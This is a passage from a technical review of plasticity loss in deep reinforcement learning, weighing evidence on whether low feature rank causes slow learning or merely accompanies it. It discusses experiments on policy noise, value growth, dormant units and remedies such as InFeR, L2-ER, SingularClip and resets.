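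Grieco and colleagues tested their theorems about gradient size and sharpest curvature, described earlier, by tracking both quantities while training the simulated arm. They reset σ to its initial value every 500 iterations. On average, gradient size scaled as about σ^−1.2 and the sharpest curvature as about σ^−2.2, close to the predicted powers of −1 and −2. They did not measure Hessian rank in their experiments.

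Their other experiments suggest that the agent's weights may still be able to learn when σ is too small. After pretraining the arm to reach target positions, they locked its base joint and continued training. Resetting σ to 1 while keeping the other weights let the agent solve the altered task within 100 iterations. Agents that kept their small σ did much worse, even with an exploration bonus. Since the network adapted so quickly after the reset, the problem was probably poor exploration rather than the kind of plasticity loss that a probe task measures. However, the researchers did not compare it with a fresh network.

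Grieco and colleagues also retrained PPO on the ant with changing friction, forcing σ to follow the values recorded from an agent with L2 regularisation. Ordinary PPO then did about as well as the regularised agent. They conclude that σ fully explains why such remedies work, but the result doesn't establish this, because a larger σ might also protect the features, and they reported neither feature rank nor dead units.

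The theorem may help explain the collapses in robot control, but it doesn't apply to those in Atari, where actions are discrete and there is no σ. Moalla and colleagues' robot policies computed σ from the features, so damage to the features could also change how much the agent explored. In these tasks, the ratios approached zero and infinity before the collapse, which a small σ could cause without any loss of rank. If the mean action moves by 0.05, the probability density at the old mean falls by only 0.1 percent when σ is 1, but to about four millionths of its former value when σ is 0.01.

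### Language models trained with rewards

Policy-gradient methods also train language models, which choose each piece of text, or *token*, as an action. Aligned features could let updates spread between contexts in these models too. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) reports the average cosine similarity between feature vectors from different samples, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. It was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Tomihari also proved that if no two feature vectors have a negative inner product, rewarding a token in one context pushes the final layer towards that token in every other context. This resembles the toy example, but high similarity isn't evidence that reinforcement learning lowered the rank. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that reinforcement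 learning largely preserved a model's original features, whereas supervised fine-tuning replaced many of them.

Supervised fine-tuning can also make later reinforcement learning less effective. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes over the data. The 32-pass model gained much less from reinforcement learning, and its weights changed less even though its gradients were larger. Its token entropy had already dropped to 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the 2-pass model, so it probably tried too few different answers to learn much from rewards. As with the robot arm, poor exploration could explain part of the apparent loss of plasticity.

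In the most direct test, reward training improved later learning. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a simple two-turn game. Both copies in a pair received the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. After 64 updates, each copy learned a new game with a fresh optimiser.

Copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved faster on the new game, with an average gain in expected reward 3.8 percentage points higher than that of copies with no reward training. Copies with unrelated rewards learned about as fast as those with no reward training. Schulz then approximated each copy using its starting answers and its output gradients, which also define the neural tangent kernel. Swapping the gradients between paired copies reversed the predicted advantage, while the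 starting answers alone predicted almost no advantage. The benefit therefore came from how a training step changed the outputs, although Schulz did not measure the kernel's rank.

Sixty-four updates on a toy game are too few to reveal a slow decline. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that GPT-style models eventually lose plasticity during long next-token training, and that larger models take longer to lose it.

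## Whether low rank is a cause or a symptom

An agent with low-rank features may learn slowly because of the low rank, or because something else, such as dead units, both slows learning and lowers the rank. If dead units are the cause, raising the rank without reviving them won't help much.

How much the evidence can settle depends on which of three claims is being tested. The *strong claim* is that lower rank always means less plasticity, in any network and on any task. The *collapse claim* is that a network can't learn properly once its rank is extremely low, though a fall from 400 to 100 may do no harm. The *warning claim* is that rank is a useful sign of trouble, whatever the cause. This last claim could hold even if low rank is only a symptom and never does any damage itself.

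### A correlation that disappears in a wider sweep

Gulcehre and colleagues trained offline agents on Atari and compared each agent's srank at the end of training with its score. In a narrow sweep of one algorithm with minibatches of 32 transitions and a few learning rates, agents with higher rank scored better. When they added other models and many more hyperparameter settings in a broad sweep, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some of the added agents matched the best scores of the narrow sweep with a collapsed rank, while others had a high rank and played badly.

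Mixing different kinds of network can hide a relationship between rank and score. Suppose three ReLU agents have ranks of 20, 40 and 60 and scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, while three tanh agents have ranks of 90, 110 and 130 and all score 0.4. Rank and score correlate perfectly among the ReLU agents, but the correlation across all six agents is only 0.30.

Researchers trained agents with 256 hyperparameter configurations on two games, Asterix, where rewards are frequent, and Gravitar, where they are rare. Rank and score were strongly correlated in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks. The learning rate, which also had a large effect on rank, is another confounder.

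Nobody can set an agent's rank directly, as one sets a learning rate. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore imitated an intervention by sorting finished runs into those above and below a chosen rank and comparing their average scores. With the median rank as the dividing line, the high-rank runs beat the low-rank runs by these amounts:

| Game | ReLU | Tanh | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.089 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
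| Gravitar | 1.146 | 0.185 | 0.569 |

(The p-value printed beside the tanh figure for Asterix is 0.996, so that figure has probably lost a minus sign.)

The researchers call these differences average treatment effects but acknowledge that they may not be causal. A run with low rank may also have had a poor learning rate, and the comparison can't show which of the two lowered its score.

They also tried changes to training that were known or suspected to affect rank. One was CURL, an extra loss that compares the features of a game screen with those of a randomly altered version. With a very large weight on this loss, the rank no longer collapsed, but the agents played worse. With a moderate weight, neither rank nor score changed much. Another was sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Using some of it reduced the collapse on Atari but had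 no clear effect on scores.

Behaviour cloning gave much higher ranks than Q-learning on the same data, yet the Q-learning agents scored better. They also coped better when the researchers shifted or rescaled the screen during play. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that low rank may sometimes mean the network has learned to ignore irrelevant details.

A higher rank alone doesn't guarantee a higher score, but these experiments don't show that rank has no effect. A heavily weighted CURL loss competes with the main objective, which could cancel any benefit from the extra directions, and an agent trained by behaviour cloning can hardly score much better than the player it imitates.

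The study is also weaker evidence against the strong claim than it first appears, because it measured agents' scores rather than their plasticity. An agent that has mastered its game could have a high score, a low rank and little ability to learn anything else.

### The same rank at different stages of training

The meaning of a low rank also changes within a single run. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in offline Q-learning with ReLU networks:

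1. **Simple behaviours.** The rank drops abruptly, sometimes to a single digit, then begins to climb. The agent learns simple behaviours that earn low scores.
2. **Complex behaviours.** The rank rises and usually levels off, and the scores improve.
3. **Underfitting.** The rank collapses again, often to 1, and the scores often collapse too.

Not every agent goes through all three phases. The Ms. Pac-Man agent did, but the Ice Hockey agent never left the first phase because the recorded player was poor and most of the data was close to random play. The third phase appeared only after long training with temporal-difference learning on a fixed dataset, and suitable hyperparameters could prevent it.

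An agent with an srank of 5 could therefore be about to improve or have just failed. The researchers trained agents at 12 learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01 for 20 million steps, ten times the usual length. Both the lowest and the highest rates tended to produce low ranks, because agents at the lowest rates were still in the first phase while those at the highest had already reached the third.

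This comparison bears on the collapse claim. In the first phase the rank became extremely low, yet the agents went on to learn. Few units were dead at that point, whereas a great many were dead in the third phase. Dead units thus separate the harmless collapse from the harmful one better than the rank does. (A single very strong direction may also have exaggerated the early drop in srank, as it can with large-mean targets.)

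Agents with a very low rank late in training were underfitting. When Gulcehre and colleagues varied the learning rate and minibatch size, performance was poor only when the rank was severely low. On small control problems, networks performed badly when their rank reached 1, at which point every unit in the last hidden layer was dead. PPO's collapses on Atari ended in the same state. These results are consistent with the collapse claim, but they can't separate the effect of low rank from that of dead units.

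Errors in the value estimates are another possible common cause. In most games, agents whose value estimates were further from the returns they earned had lower ranks. An offline agent has to estimate values for actions missing from its logged data, and Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that bootstrapping spreads the resulting errors until the network enters the third phase.

They tested the warning claim directly by using rank to choose a learning rate without playing the game. For each game, they picked the agent with the highest rank or the one with the fewest dead units, then measured the choice's *regret*, or how far it fell short of the best available agent.

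| Rule for choosing | Regret after 2 million steps | Regret after 20 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rank | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Fewest dead units | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The paper's text defines higher scores as better, but its conclusions make sense only if lower scores are better. On that reading, rank was the better guide after a normal training run, and dead units were better after a very long one. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the differences are only moderately clear. Rank is a useful warning sign in these experiments, but they all used ReLU networks with one architecture and one algorithm.

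### Testing whether the correlation keeps its sign

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues measured plasticity directly in 128 DQN agents, which they trained in toy environments built from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They varied the reward rule, the images, the optimiser and the random seed. Every 5,000 steps, they tested a copy of each network on the random probe tasks described earlier.

The first of three reward rules rewarded the agent for naming an image's true class, and the second for naming a class assigned to the image at random. Under the third, a correct answer moved the agent to the next of the ten classes, a wrong answer sent it to a random class, and only the last class earned a reward.

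Lyle and colleagues reasoned that if a quantity explains the loss of plasticity, its correlation with plasticity should have the same sign in every setting. They tested four quantities: the rank of the features, the sparsity of the features, the rank of the weight matrices, and the size of the weights. All four failed the test, because the sign changed with the reward rule for the two feature properties and with the images for the two weight properties. In many settings there was no correlation, and Lyle and colleagues describe the correlations they found as weak.

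The reversed correlation is good evidence against the strong claim, because it couldn't occur if lower rank always meant less plasticity. It also weakens the warning claim, because an experimenter can't interpret a fall in rank without knowing whether rank and plasticity are positively or negatively correlated.

But Lyle and colleagues go further, and state that a quantity whose correlation changes sign can be ruled out as a causal factor. That doesn't follow. Suppose that plasticity is 0.45, minus 0.05 for each unit of some measure of how sharply the loss curves, and minus another 0.20 if the rank is below 10. Here are six invented agents that obey this rule:

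| Environment | Rank | Sharpness | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| A | 60 | 2 | 0.35 |
| A | 80 | 3 | 0.30 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0.20 |
| B | 40 | 1 | 0.40 |

In environment A, agents with higher rank are less plastic, because they also have sharper losses. In environment B, the agent with the highest rank is the most plastic. The correlation between rank and plasticity reverses even though a very low rank does cause harm.

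The correlation between rank and plasticity can also reverse in some environments even if higher rank helps at every level. Suppose ten extra feature directions always add 0.02 to plasticity, but in one environment they come with one more unit of sharpness, which subtracts 0.05. Agents with higher rank would then be less plastic in that environment. Lyle and colleagues' premise would be safer if they had compared agents matched on every other cause of plasticity loss. Their result therefore rules out rank as the only cause, but leaves open both a partial effect and an effect confined to extremely low ranks.

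One explanation for the loss of plasticity is that training changes the shape of the loss in a way that makes new tasks harder to learn. In one experiment, two networks started from the same weights and moved by steps of equal size. One followed the gradients of Q-learning, and the other moved in random directions. The loss on a probe task became more sharply curved in both, but the largest curvatures grew much faster in the trained network. Its gradients for different inputs also began to conflict, which didn't happen in the random walk. The problem therefore depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as how far they move.

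It is equally hard to tell whether the shape of the loss is a cause or a symptom. In the Atari game Freeway, every run that failed to improve had nearly parallel gradients throughout, and every run that learned had left that state. Lyle and colleagues say they don't know whether the parallel gradients cause the failure or accompany it. They also found no obvious link between the curvatures of the loss and the agents' scores across the 57 games.

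### Falling rank without lost plasticity, and the reverse

Supervised learning offers cleaner counterexamples, because the experimenter controls the data. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023), Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues trained networks on 1,280 MNIST images and reshuffled the labels after every 200 passes. They ran each configuration 30 times and measured the training error at the end of each task, so an error that rises from task to task means lost plasticity.

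ReLU and leaky ReLU networks lost plasticity. Tanh networks at first did not, even though their feature rank dropped early on, which is a direct counterexample to the strong claim that low rank causes plasticity loss. When the researchers continued for more tasks, the tanh networks eventually lost plasticity too, by which time their feature rank was constant. The early drop may have done delayed damage, but a constant rank can't explain why the decline began when it did.

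The researchers then trained leaky ReLU networks with a penalty on

*σ₁² − σ_d²*,

the gap between the largest and smallest squared singular values of the feature matrix. The penalty pushes the network to use all its directions equally. Between the fifth and tenth tasks the feature rank rose, but so did the error. A high rank was therefore not enough to preserve plasticity.

A third kind of counterexample comes from Lewandowski and colleagues, who devised a penalty that keeps the overall distribution of a layer's weights close to what it was at initialisation. It sorts the current and initial weights by size and compares them in order, so an individual weight can change a lot if others change to take its place. On four longer sequences of image tasks, networks with this penalty stayed plastic, yet their feature rank often fell, and it rose only on CIFAR-10.

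These results count heavily against the strong claim, but they provide little evidence about the collapse claim, because none of them shows a network learning well with only a few directions left. The networks were also not reinforcement-learning agents, so they were not trained on bootstrapped targets.

Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the loss of plasticity to a fall in the rank of the Hessian at the start of each new task, a general idea that Prakash and colleagues later developed. Computing the full Hessian takes too much computation, so they estimate its rank from the gradients *gᵢ* of the loss on individual examples. They make these gradients the columns of a matrix *G*, compute the srank of *GᵀG*, and divide it by the largest possible value. In a network with one output, each entry of *GᵀG* is the neural tangent kernel's entry for two examples, multiplied by the derivative of the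 loss with respect to the output on each. The measure therefore depends on the whole network and on its errors on the new task.

On all four sequences, this estimate fell in the networks that lost plasticity and stayed roughly level in those that didn't. It also fell when the tanh networks eventually began to decline. It tracked plasticity loss better than feature rank did in the same experiments, but this is still only a correlation. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what makes the directions of curvature disappear, and their approximation became less accurate as plasticity declined. In the later comparison by Wang and colleagues on shuffled MNIST, feature rank was the better predictor.

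Features can also become a poor starting point for later learning without becoming low-rank. Lyle's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, distinguishes extreme feature collapse in games with rare rewards from a subtler problem that also affects games with frequent rewards. Early in training, an agent's targets have little structure, and the agent tends to memorise them. Networks that first learned rapidly varying functions interpolated poorly between their training points when later trained on a value function.

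Fitting functions that give similar states very different outputs should push those states' features apart and, if anything, raise the rank. An agent could therefore gain rank while becoming worse at learning smooth, structured targets. A probe made of random targets might also miss this problem, because treating similar states alike doesn't help a network fit them.

### Separating rank collapse from growing value estimates

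In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the loss of feature directions and active units in value networks from growth in |Q|, the average size of the network's value estimates. The two problems often appear together. The study covers 612 training runs, mostly of soft actor-critic, on five simulated robot tasks, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 gradient updates per environment step.

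The networks had two hidden layers of 2,048 units and no normalisation, a design chosen to make failures common. In a comparable test with ordinary 256-unit layers and smaller batches, none of 24 runs diverged. Training stopped automatically if the loss exceeded 10⁸ or |Q| exceeded 10⁶. Rank here means the entropy rank of the value network's last hidden layer.

The clearest result comes from HalfCheetah with 16 updates per step. When learning began, the median rank fell from 415 to 120, and more than three quarters of the units ended up dormant. Even so, |Q| stayed in the hundreds, the guard stopped no runs, and the agents kept improving. Their median return rose from about 25 between steps 20,000 and 30,000 to about 425 at step 60,000.

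This result supports the view that a large fall in rank needn't stop an agent from learning. It doesn't test the collapse claim, because 120 directions is far from an extreme low. Nearly all of the fall came at the start of learning, and measuring from the untrained network makes it look larger. Measured from its highest value after learning began, the rank fell by only about 5 percent in the first 30,000 steps.

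"Recoverable" is a slightly misleading word for this result, because the return rose again but the rank did not. The old networks were also evidently limiting the agents' performance. When Bu and colleagues periodically replaced the value networks with fresh ones, the agents finished ahead in all six paired runs, with a median return of 1,229 instead of 506. A reset changes much more than rank, so the gain can't be attributed to rank.

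Ant is a more extreme case. With four updates per step, its median rank fell by 97 percent within 30,000 steps, and no run recorded a positive return within 80,000 steps. The collapse claim predicts this, but |Q| was also growing quickly in the same runs, so either problem could have caused the poor returns.

To see which measurements give early warning of divergence, the researchers used Walker2d and Ant with four updates per step, where some runs diverged and others with identical settings did not. The guard stopped 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant. The table shows how often each measurement, taken at step 15,000, would correctly distinguish a run that the guard later stopped from one that it didn't. The last two columns show how many training steps would be saved by abandoning suspicious runs at that point, after subtracting 80,000 steps for each run abandoned by mistake.

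| Measurement | Correct, Walker2d | Correct, Ant | Saved, Walker2d | Saved, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in \|Q\| | 78% | 98% | 444,000 | 247,000 |
| Fall in rank since learning began | 79% | 94% | 438,000 | 151,000 |
| Dormant units | No better than chance | No better than chance | −261,000 | −80,000 |

Rank works well as a warning sign here, and this result is the best support for the warning claim in any of these studies. However, an experimenter has to ignore the initial drop in rank and measure only what happens afterwards. Growth in |Q| is a more convenient signal because training already computes |Q|. It was also more reliable in 24 runs with finer logging, where |Q| departed from its earlier level before every stop, but rank did so in only 14.

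These forecasts are about divergence rather than plasticity. Each agent trained on a single task, and its network was never tested on a probe task or compared with a freshly initialized network on new targets.

The study can't establish which problem causes the other, either, because layer normalisation slowed the growth in |Q|, kept units active and preserved the rank all at once. There were no stops in the 32 Walker2d runs with normalisation, compared with 17 in the paired runs without it. In the pairs where neither run diverged, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without, so a higher rank again came with worse performance.

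The other half of the title is also doubtful. Of the four HalfCheetah agents that continued to 200,000 steps, the one whose |Q| passed 6,000 did end far below its best return, while the three whose |Q| stayed near 300 or below finished at or close to theirs. But the guard stopped only four of the eight Ant runs continued to the same length, and in the other four |Q| peaked and then fell more than tenfold without intervention. No one knows whether the stopped runs would also have recovered.

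## What happens when the rank is raised

If low rank slows learning, raising the rank should speed it up. Researchers have tried this in many ways, but every method also changes something else in the network, so a higher rank may not be the reason when an agent improves. Failures are easier to interpret, because if the rank rises and the agent still learns slowly, low rank wasn't the main obstacle. Many tests also measure scores on a single task, which are weak evidence of how well the network would learn the next one.

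### Evening out the singular values

Gradient descent can't increase srank directly, because srank is a whole number. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a smooth substitute to the loss of their value networks,

*0.001 · (σ₁² − σ_min²)*,

where σ₁ and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the features in a minibatch. The penalty is zero when all the singular values are equal, which is also when srank is highest.

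With the penalty, srank in their maze fell gently and then levelled off, much as it does in supervised learning. On Atari it generally rose. The scores changed as follows:

| Agent | Games improved | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, offline | 16 of 16 | +74.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning, offline | 11 of 16 | +14.1% |
| Rainbow, online with extra gradient steps | not given | +20.6% |
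| DQN, online with extra gradient steps | not given | −11.5% |

The percentage gain for offline DQN is large partly because DQN performs poorly on small logged datasets, which makes the baseline low. In online training, the same penalty improved one agent's performance and worsened the other's.

The penalty also does more than raise the rank. Suppose the singular values are 10, 2, 0.5 and 0.1. Lowering the largest slightly reduces the penalty 100 times as much as raising the smallest by the same amount, so gradient descent will mostly weaken the strongest direction. It can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all the features at once. Scaling them to a tenth of their size cuts the penalty from 99.99 to 1.00 but leaves srank at 3. In a value network, the strongest direction often carries the average value, so the penalty may help by limiting runaway value estimates. Penalising σ₁² alone would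 show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

Kumar and colleagues concede that their penalty treats a symptom rather than the cause. None of these agents was then trained on a second game. Lewandowski and colleagues found that the same kind of penalty didn't stop their classifiers from losing plasticity.

### Preserving the initial features

Lyle and colleagues tried to keep some of the features that a network starts with. Their method, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), attaches ten extra linear outputs, or heads, to the last hidden layer. It then adds to the loss a multiple of

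*E[Σᵢ (gᵢ(s; θ) − 100 · gᵢ(s; θ₀))²]*,

where *gᵢ* is the output of head *i*, θ the current weights and θ₀ the initial ones. If a head initially outputs 0.02 in one state and −0.01 in another, its targets are 2 and −1. A network whose features are zero in every state can't produce both.

Features that span ten directions are enough for all ten heads to match their targets, so InFeR guards against an extreme collapse but doesn't push for a high rank. On Atari, it tended to raise the number of singular values above the fixed cut-off throughout training. Some of that rise may only be due to larger features, because the factor of 100 encourages them to grow and this count depends on their size.

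InFeR improved Rainbow's overall performance across 57 Atari games, mainly in games where Rainbow had been far below human level. It slowed Rainbow's progress in some others, including Asteroids and Jamesbond. Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimated values, improved only slightly on average and gained significantly only in games with rare rewards.

Double DQN explores crudely, by taking occasional random actions, and it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge throughout training. When InFeR was added, it overtook ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million frames. Lyle and colleagues conclude that poor representations, as well as poor exploration, hold agents back in such games.

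The result can also be interpreted as an improvement in exploration. An agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from, however plastic its network is, so InFeR must have changed the agent's behavior before it could affect how well the agent learned from rewards. When all the features are zero, the same action has the highest estimated value in every state, and the agent repeats it except when it acts at random. InFeR could plausibly change this by making the features differ between states, so that the preferred action also differs and the agent wanders further.

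Lyle and colleagues also tested whether giving the final layer more directions would be enough to improve performance. They took a Rainbow agent without InFeR, appended the outputs of a randomly initialised network to its learned features, and trained the final layer on both. The agent did no better than ordinary Rainbow. This counts against the simplest explanation of why low rank hurts performance, that the final layer has too few directions to combine. The random directions may not have been useful ones, but InFeR also preserves randomly chosen directions, and it did help. Its benefit must therefore come largely from its effect on the earlier layers.

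InFeR restricts how the network can change, which could explain why it hurt performance in some games. A second test supports this explanation. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced InFeR's disadvantage in those games, eliminated it or turned it into an advantage.

Training agents to predict random extra signals also kept the rank higher and raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge. But in complex games with frequent rewards, the extra predictions could slow learning, presumably because they interfered with the real objective.

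The best evidence on later learning comes from the repeatedly changing MNIST targets, where InFeR reduced the error. This result and the smaller deficits of Ahn and colleagues' PPO agents suggest that InFeR protects plasticity, but neither shows that it does so by raising the rank.

### Rewarding a high rank directly

The most informative test of rank comes from *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, because it separates a reward for high rank from the other remedy used with it. Prakash and colleagues trained networks to minimise

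*task loss + λ‖θ‖² − β · (entropy rank of the features, averaged over layers)*.

The middle term is ordinary L2 regularisation. The full method, L2-ER, uses both extra terms. The researchers also trained networks with each extra term alone and with neither, on three sequences of image-classification tasks and on the ant with changing friction. They compared these with three other methods, including spectral regularisation, which keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix near a target.

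| Method | Shuffled MNIST | ImageNet pairs | Growing CIFAR | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Rank reward only | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| L2 only | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Rank reward and L2 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Continual backpropagation | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Layer normalisation and L2 | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Spectral regularisation | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |

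"Kept" means that the researchers judged the network to have kept its plasticity. On shuffled MNIST, for example, networks with L2 alone still lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy over 800 tasks. For growing CIFAR, where the number of classes rises from 5 to 100, a network had to beat one reinitialised at every task. Most results are averages of five runs, and those for ImageNet are averages of ten.

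The rank reward alone failed in all four tests, while L2 alone succeeded in three. This is evidence against low feature rank being the main cause of plasticity loss. However, one network trained with only the rank reward did keep its plasticity over the whole ImageNet sequence.

The evidence for raising rank comes mostly from the ImageNet column, where L2 alone failed but the combination succeeded. The combination used a learning rate of 0.001 there, while L2 alone used 0.0001. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers also tried 0.001 with L2 alone and found the lower rate better. A rank reward may therefore help once something else keeps the weights from growing too large.

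The ant task is the only reinforcement-learning test of the four, and it provides little evidence about rank because L2 regularization was enough on its own. The reward for higher rank was also weak in that test, since its learning rate in the combined method was a hundredth of the main task's.

Prakash and colleagues use the Hessian to explain why L2 regularization is needed. The rank reward acts only on the part of the Hessian that an approximation based on features and gradients can capture. Adding *λ‖θ‖²* to the loss adds 2λ to every eigenvalue, so a large enough λ stops the rest of the Hessian from cancelling that part.

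L2 regularization raises the rank of the Hessian, but the added curvature comes from the penalty and doesn't help the network learn more about the task. Suppose the task loss is completely flat along some weight *w*. With λ = 0.001, the penalty λ*w*² gives the total loss a curvature of 0.002 in that direction, and training pulls *w* towards zero whatever the new labels are. L2 more likely helps because small weights keep predictions from becoming overconfident and make each training step larger in proportion to the weights.

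L2 doesn't need a high feature rank to work, either, as Dohare and colleagues' results on Online Permuted MNIST showed.

In one experiment, Prakash and colleagues lowered the rank instead. They gave some of the simplified networks, which have one trained layer, low-rank features at the start, and these networks lost plasticity faster. The feature values can't have caused this, because they don't enter that model's kernel. The kernel does depend on which inputs switch each unit on, and units with similar incoming weights switch on and off for similar inputs. A low-rank start can therefore reduce plasticity through its effect on the whole network, even if the final layer has no difficulty.

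### Clipping the singular values of the weights

A weight matrix can also become lopsided, with a few very large singular values and many tiny ones. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) argue in *SingularClip* that this slows learning because gradients pass back through the matrix to reach earlier layers. The matrix multiplies the part of the gradient along direction *i* by the singular value σᵢ, so when a new task needs a direction with σᵢ = 0.01, the earlier layers receive 1 percent of that part of the gradient. The lopsidedness does no harm if new tasks use the same strong directions as earlier ones.

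Kastner and colleagues' remedy, SingularClip, periodically moves every singular value into the range from 1/*c* to *c*. With *c* = 2, the values 8, 1 and 0.01 become 2, 1 and 0.5, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest drops from 800 to 4. They prove that no smaller change to the matrix, measured by the sum of squared changes to its entries, would bring all the values into the range.

Clipping singular values doesn't guarantee high-rank features. At *c* = 4, the setting for reinforcement learning, one matrix can still stretch one direction 16 times as much as another, and three in a row can stretch it 4,096 times as much. Clipping also doesn't necessarily revive dead units, because a unit with a very negative bias outputs zero even if the weight matrix stretches every direction equally.

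The researchers tested whether a lopsided spectrum causes slow learning by initializing networks with one. They set *d* singular values in each matrix to 1 and the rest to around 0.00001, then rescaled each matrix to the same overall size. Networks with fewer large values needed more steps to fit a set of MNIST images perfectly. This is unusually direct evidence that losing directions can slow learning, because no earlier training had damaged the networks in other ways.

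This experiment still doesn't test feature rank alone, because the manipulation also weakens the forward signals and the backward gradients in every layer. It also makes the remaining singular values larger, since the overall size is fixed. Four equal values are each five times as large as 100 equal values would be, which changes how sensitive the network is to each training step.

Kastner and colleagues also proved that if the new task depends on the weakest directions, the learning time of a two-layer linear network grows at least with the logarithm of the condition number. Raising the condition number from 100 to 10,000 only doubles that logarithm, so the guaranteed slowdown is modest.

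On five sequences of image tasks, SingularClip had higher training accuracy than six alternatives, including normalisation layers, whole-network resets and spectral regularisation. Accuracy is averaged over the course of each task, so networks that learn faster score higher. In three of the sequences, only the labels change between tasks, so features learned on earlier tasks can help a network learn faster than one that has been reset.

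Kastner and colleagues compared plain soft actor-critic with two variants, one with periodic resets and one with periodic clipping, on simulated control tasks. With one gradient update per environment step, the plain agent did best. With four or eight updates, resets and clipping both improved relative to the plain agent, and clipping beat resets at every setting, including one update.

Resets can erase what an agent has learned before it earns any reward. In humanoid-stand, agents need about 400,000 steps to earn a reward, but the resets came every 200,000 steps. The agent with resets never earned one, while the agent with clipping kept enough of what it had learned to earn rewards and outperformed the plain agent.

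The researchers then used clipping instead of resets in BRO, a stronger agent that normally relies on resets. The clipped version learned faster for about 800,000 steps, after which the two versions performed similarly. All these agents trained on one task at a time, so the experiments show that clipping can replace a reset, but not that it helps an agent move from one task to the next.

### Reducing churn and favouring recent data

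Churn reduction is meant to preserve the rank of the neural tangent kernel rather than the rank of the features. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, proposed CHAIN, which penalises unwanted changes in both the value estimates and the policy. They argue that this pushes the kernel's off-diagonal entries towards zero and so keeps its rank from falling.

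A network can reduce churn in two ways, only one of which raises the rank. In the two-state example, removing the off-diagonal entries of the final layer's kernel cuts its condition number from about 1,450 to 1.1. Dividing every entry by ten also cuts churn tenfold, but the condition number stays the same and the network just learns more slowly.

The evidence about later learning is stronger for C-CHAIN, the later version for task sequences, than for most methods. Tang and colleagues tested it in 24 continual reinforcement-learning environments, including control tasks and simple video games, and measured average performance over the whole sequence. C-CHAIN improved on ordinary training and beat related methods in most environments. They attribute this to two effects of the penalty, which makes the gradients for different inputs less alike and adjusts the size of the training steps. The first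 effect could preserve the kernel's rank, while the second could help even if the rank stayed the same. Giving an ordinary agent the step sizes that C-CHAIN produced could separate the two effects.

Sample weight decay, from Wu and colleagues, changes only which experience the agent trains on. Its weight for a stored transition is

*max(w_min, 1 − age/T)*,

and the probability of sampling the transition is proportional to this weight. In the earlier example, ten episodes of a new game made up only 1 percent of the buffer. With a *T* of 100 episodes and no minimum weight, they would make up 19 percent of the training data.

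Wu and colleagues report gains of 13.7 to 30.1 percent across several agents and benchmarks. On Humanoid Run, a simulated running task, the gain was largest when the agent made five updates per environment step. There the method also beat Shrink and Perturb, plasticity injection and ReGraMa, which resets units that receive small gradients. Combining it with Shrink and Perturb worked best.

On Humanoid Run, methods that refresh the network had no advantage over one that only changes the data, which suggests that low rank was not the main obstacle. But fresh data can improve performance without improving plasticity, because recent experience is closer to the states that the current policy visits, where errors affect the agent's return. Wu and colleagues found that fewer units received very small gradients in the middle and late stages of training, so the network also changed. The experiments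 used single tasks, and the method might help more after a task switch, when old data are least relevant, but it would also speed up forgetting.

### Remedies that don't target rank

Layer normalisation preserved the rank in the runs by Bu and colleagues, but it can slow learning over long training as the weights grow. If a layer's output doesn't depend on the overall size of its weights, doubling the weights halves the gradient. A plain gradient step is then half as long and the weights are twice as large, so the relative change is a quarter of what it was. Researchers therefore often combine normalisation with L2 regularisation or rescale the weights to a fixed size. In the comparison by Prakash and colleagues, layer normalisation failed on shuffled MNIST even with L2.

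*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* proposes penalising the distance between the current weights and their initial values. InFeR applies a similar penalty to the network's outputs, which leaves individual weights freer to move. The looser penalty by Lewandowski and colleagues kept networks plastic even though their feature rank often fell, so this kind of remedy can work without maintaining the rank.

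Resetting dormant units, as ReDo does, removes one possible cause of both low rank and slow learning. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, PPO with ReDo kept the share of dormant units near zero, while other continual-learning methods only slowed its rise. However, networks trained on HalfCheetah and on Kinetix, a set of simulated physics tasks, had almost no dormant units to reset. Any loss of plasticity there must have another cause, so resetting dormant units can't fix it.

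Whole-network resets restore the rank, the size of the weights and the number of live units all at once. They are therefore the best way to show that the old weights were a problem, but they reveal little about what was wrong with them. The rank may not stay high after a reset either, since Kumar and colleagues saw it collapse again within each round of fitting. *AltNet* makes resets less disruptive by alternating between two networks, so that one can act while the other relearns. Its results measure only performance, so they don't show whether rank was involved.

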